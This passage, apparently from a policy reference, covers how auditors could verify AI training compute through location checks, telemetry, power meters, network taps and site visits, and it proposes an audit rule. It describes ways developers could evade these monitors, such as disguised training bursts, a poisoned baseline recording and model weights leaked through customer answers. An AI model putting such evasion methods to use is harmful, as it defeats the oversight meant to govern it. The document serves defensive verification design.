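Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server's query within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away, allowing for the return trip. The owner can delay the answer but can't make it travel faster, so a chip in Asia can't appear to be in Texas. The method can still miss a chip's move to a warehouse across town. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, acknowledges that the method is much less precise than GPS but considers a software-only version feasible and relatively cheap.

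The chip proves its identity with a secret key. Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract the key and could then answer from another device. They propose instead identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware, and in small tests they re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy.

Either way, the auditor can query only registered chips, so the 750 undeclared chips from the earlier example would never receive a signal.

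### Hardware attestation and chip telemetry

Hardware attestation lets an auditor send a chip a challenge and get back a signed statement of its configuration and state. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location checks, notes that modern AI chips can already do this and that cloud companies use it to protect customers' work. An auditor could use it to detect older chips listed as newer ones, or the reverse. However, the auditor must trust the chip's key and its maker, and the statement doesn't show how many operations the chip performed in an earlier period. The chip would need a tamper-resistant operation counter to show that. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop one, and another four years before enough chips have it.

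Telemetry is the stream of readings that a chip already produces about itself. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether these readings reveal when a chip is training an AI model. They recorded nine readings once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use, over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training and other work, and was right 98.2% of the time.

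It wrongly flagged other work as training in 3.06% of cases. If 20,000 chips were serving customers and the same error rate applied, about 600 of them would be wrongly flagged as training at any moment. An auditor would therefore have to look for patterns across many chips and over longer periods.

Rahman and Tajdari also tried to fool the classifier in five rounds of tests. In the last round, the evader knew how the classifier worked and could, for example, train in short bursts that straddled two measurement windows. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% against new disguises of this kind. Disguised training spread over several chips was much easier to catch, at 99.6% or more, which is encouraging because large models need thousands of chips.

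All these figures assume that nobody has altered the readings. A developer that owns the hardware can change what the software reports, so Rahman and Tajdari call for protected counters, signed transmission and a monitoring program that the owner can't replace. A cloud customer controls only its own software, so a cloud company can read the counters without trusting the customer.

### Satellite images and power data

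Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal undeclared data centers by their heat. Infrared imaging is the only tool here that works without a declared site or the owner's consent. It gives a location and perhaps a rough size, but it can't show who uses the building or what the chips compute. A hidden room that draws one megawatt would be hard to notice at a 28-megawatt site.

An auditor can measure electricity use from outside the chip, without relying on the developer's software. The simplest check compares the total with what the declared work should have used. But the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the developer controls. For example, a developer might declare 100 trillion operations that could plausibly take between 1 and 1.4 joules per trillion. If it runs them at 1 joule per trillion, it uses 100 joules, but the auditor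 has to allow for 140. The developer can use the spare 40 joules to run 50 trillion hidden operations at 0.8 joules per trillion.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) estimates how much hidden work a power meter could miss. The estimate includes the energy a developer can free by making idle equipment draw less, and it is capped at what the machine has time to do. Based on measurements of Nvidia A100 chips, the paper finds that in the worst case a meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full declared capacity. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format. It falls to 0.059 under the strictest extra conditions, which include an auditor who can re-run the declared work.

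Even that may be too much near a threshold. The developer with 3,000 declared chips reported 9.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and those chips could have done 2.3 × 10²⁵ at full speed. If the A100 result applied to them, the auditor could not exclude another 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which could bring the total to 1.07 × 10²⁵, just over the EU threshold.

Power data are better for detecting training than for measuring how much takes place. Chips that train together alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that tracks this rhythm as it drifts. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The best disguise they found, which varies the work in each cycle, hid training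 in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the meter still detected at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small training experiments, the disguise required 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result. Nobody has yet tested the method at a real data center, and other machines with a regular cycle can trigger false alarms.

A probe on a single chip's power cable gives far more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy on types of model that their classifier had not seen. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead used a monitor that learned only what the declared work looks like and raised an alarm at anything else. On one chip running a small model, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among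 customer requests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

The monitor learns from a recording of declared work, which is its weak point. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the half-hour of recordings that set the alarm threshold, and the monitor then missed one type of hidden training completely. It raised no extra alarms, so the auditor would have had no warning. Someone independent therefore has to watch the recording being made, and later run known training on the chip to test the alarm.

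### Network taps

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable, for every link between a data center and the outside world. The taps turn the traffic into hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data, and send only the hashes to the auditor, while the developer keeps the data. Months later, the auditor can pick some hashes at random and have the developer submit the matching data to a secure computer, which checks the data against the hashes and can re-run the work. The developer fails the check if it has deleted or edited the data.

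Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates the materials for the taps at $885,000 for a 200,000-chip site costing about $9.3 billion, or roughly 0.01% of the site's cost. The estimate allows for 100 times more traffic than expected. Taps on the fibre links between chips inside the building would show more of the computation, but would add an estimated 0.2% to 1.5% to the site's cost. They would also miss traffic on the short copper cables within a rack, which newer designs use to connect more and more chips.

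Taps at the edge of a site make it harder to get a secretly trained model out unnoticed, though they don't prevent the training itself. A developer could still hide the model's data in small variations in its answers to customers. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 chips working at full capacity could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days, unless the auditor can reproduce the answers exactly. A developer could also carry the model out on a storage drive, so Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone guards the building.

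### Tools that depend on a visit

| Tool | Work on site first | Job of a visit it could take over | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed video | None | Looking at listed servers | Rooms off camera, staged scenes |
| Sealed cameras | Installation, then seal checks | Watching for chips that come or go | Chips already inside, unwatched doors |
| Location checks | None for the software version | Confirming that listed chips are still in the region | Unlisted chips, short moves |
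| Attestation | None on recent chips | Confirming chip types | Unlisted chips, past work |
| Telemetry | None in a rented cloud; otherwise protected counters | Spotting undeclared training on listed chips | Unlisted chips |
| Probe on a chip | Installation and a witnessed recording | Checking what a listed chip is doing | Chips without a probe |
| Building power meter | Installation on every power feed | Noticing unlisted equipment | The purpose of the work |
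| Network taps | Installation on every outside link | Testing the developer's logs | Anything carried out by hand |
| Satellite images | None | Looking for undeclared buildings | Everything indoors |

Tools that need no on-site work mostly check chips the developer has already declared. To detect unlisted equipment inside a known building, the auditor needs instruments on the building's power feeds, cables or doors, and someone has to confirm that every feed, cable or door has one.

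Cankaya's working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a system that governments could add to existing data centers within weeks or months. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk. Physical security is a prerequisite for the system, and the paper calls for continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, everyone who enters, the equipment they touch and the cabling of the taps. Inspectors would periodically examine random samples of the seals, sensors and optical parts. Cankaya expects the system to be acceptable only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

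This design is for rival governments with the best hackers in the world. An auditor checking a company for the company's own regulator could probably accept weaker protection, but would still face the practical problem that a meter on one power cable is no use if the developer can run a second cable around it.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that, conversely, physical inspections can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. For the next few years, that may be the more common substitution.

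### What the emissions waiver implies for compute

In the EU ETS, a fiscal gas meter can replace a visit because the gas supplier loses money if the meter reads low. A compute auditor can apply the same test to each source of evidence by asking who controls it and whether that party would lose from an error in the developer's favour. A cloud company's bill and a power company's meter both pass, because each company wants to be paid for everything it supplies. Telemetry that the developer collects and exports fails, and so does video that the developer's employee films.

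Waivers of site visits in emissions verification do little to expose fuels that an operator leaves out. A compute auditor would likewise need a safeguard against unlisted equipment, in addition to one for the listed chips. Location checks and attestation could cover the listed chips, but detecting unlisted equipment requires instruments around the whole building.

### A proposed rule for compute auditors

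The following rule is this reference's own proposal. No regulator has adopted it, and trials would have to test its numbers.

1. At the first audit, the auditor visits every site where the developer controls at least 1,000 advanced chips. At the speed and utilisation in the earlier examples, 1,000 chips reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 290 days. For rented chips, the cloud company's records can replace the visit from the start, provided the auditor gets them directly and the company has no financial stake in the developer.
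2. At later audits, the auditor may skip a visit if independent safeguards cover both the listed chips and any unlisted equipment. The regulator must approve this in advance, because the auditor saves work by staying away.
3. The longest gap between physical visits is 12 months, or 24 months with an approved waiver. The auditor gives no more than two days' notice.
4. The auditor must visit within 30 days if the developer opens a new cluster, adds more than 10% to its chips, or connects a new power feed or outside network link. A change of auditor, a broken seal or an unexplained alarm or outage has the same effect. So does a compute claim less than 30% below a legal threshold, since the EU accepts estimates with an error of that size.
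5. If an emergency prevents a visit, the auditor can use directed video. The audit result remains provisional until a physical visit, which must follow within 60 days of the site reopening.
6. The audit report gives the date and type of the last visit to each site and the reason for any waiver. It names who installed and who controls each safeguard, and lists every period when one was not working. It also states what share of the claimed compute came from sites that no auditor has seen.

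Article 34a of the AVR has no deadline, so the 60-day limit adds one. The two-year limit is shorter than the three-year cycle for emissions because data centers change faster than most boilers. Without the last disclosure, a reader could assume that an auditor had visited every site.

### The developer's own campus

Suppose the developer with 20,000 chips keeps them in two halls on its own land. At the first audit, the auditor tests a sample of the chips and walks through every room. The auditor also installs meters on the power feeds, taps on the outgoing fibre and cameras at the doors. At $50,000 each, the price used earlier, the chips cost about $1 billion. Even if the taps cost as much as estimated for a site ten times larger, they would add less than 0.1% to that cost.

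A year later, nothing has changed. Location checks place the chips in the right region, the meters match the declared load, and the cameras have recorded only replacement parts. The regulator can approve a waiver of that year's visit, and the auditor returns the year after.

If the developer instead opens a third hall with 5,000 chips in June, the auditor has to visit by July. Even if the developer did not report the hall, the meters would register the increase in load from 28 megawatts to about 35.

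These safeguards work only on the campus. Like a visit, they would not reveal chips at an undeclared second site.

### Rented cloud capacity

Another developer rents 3,000 chips for 90 days. The cloud company bills it for about 6.5 million chip-hours and confirms the figure directly to the auditor. If the developer says half of those hours went to serving customers, the cloud company can check that claim against telemetry that the developer can't alter. The auditor can therefore skip the visit, even at the first audit.

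The main risk is that the developer also used a second provider. Ansari rates cloud billing records as usable today but notes that each provider's records cover only its own customers. If the developer also rented 750 chips elsewhere, the first provider's bill would be correct, but the compute claim would still be too low. The auditor should therefore examine the developer's payments and ask the other large providers whether it was a customer. Those providers would have to cooperate voluntarily or under contract.

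The waiver does not apply if the cloud company has invested in the developer or supplied the chips for free. The auditor would then have to go to the cloud company's offices and trace the hours in its scheduling system, much as a verifier visits an airline's office.

### A shared building

A third developer owns 3,000 chips in two rented halls of a building with a dozen other tenants. Location checks work as well here as on a campus. If the landlord bills each tenant from a separate electricity meter, the developer's readings are independent evidence of how much power the two halls use.

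Covering unlisted equipment is much harder. A meter for the whole building measures the developer's load together with the other tenants'. The tenants may share network switches, so a tap could copy other companies' traffic, and those companies could refuse to allow it. They could also object to cameras in the corridors. The developer might also use a third hall under another company's name, and the location check can't distinguish between halls.

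The shared building therefore doesn't qualify for a waiver, and the auditor has to visit at least every 12 months. The auditor should inspect both halls and the rooms where the power and network cables come together, and get the tenant list from the landlord. If the landlord won't open the other halls, the auditor has to disclose that in the audit report. This developer may have the fewest chips on any one site and still need the most visits, just as a small brickworks can need more visits than a larger dairy.

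### The case against an annual visit

Training runs can be much shorter than the gap between visits. Suppose a developer uses undeclared chips for 90 days and the auditor comes on random days of the year. The chance that at least one of n visits falls within the run is:

1 − (1 − 90/365)ⁿ

One visit a year has a 25% chance of taking place during a training run, and four visits have a 68% chance of catching it at least once. The auditor would need 11 visits a year to reach 95%, and would still have to recognise what the chips were doing. The auditor can plan a visit around a run that the developer has reported in advance, but the regulator may not know about runs that a developer expects to stay below the threshold.

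The hardware changes during the year too. Cankaya and colleagues cite a training run at Meta in which 16,384 chips had 419 interruptions in 54 days. At that rate, 20,000 chips would have about 3,500 a year. Some interruptions need only a restart, but others require new parts, so a chip list from January may be out of date by spring. Monitoring tools can also become less reliable. In Kimpson's tests, a monitor trained on a few minutes of one day's recording flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days. An auditor who came once a year might find that the monitor had been useless for months.

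These objections are reasons not to rely on visits alone, and they make continuous records more valuable. If taps have stored hashes since January, an auditor who arrives in November can still test the developer's claims about a run in March. But the taps, meters and probes need more frequent attention than an annual visit provides, so the largest sites may need resident inspectors, which developers would probably resist.
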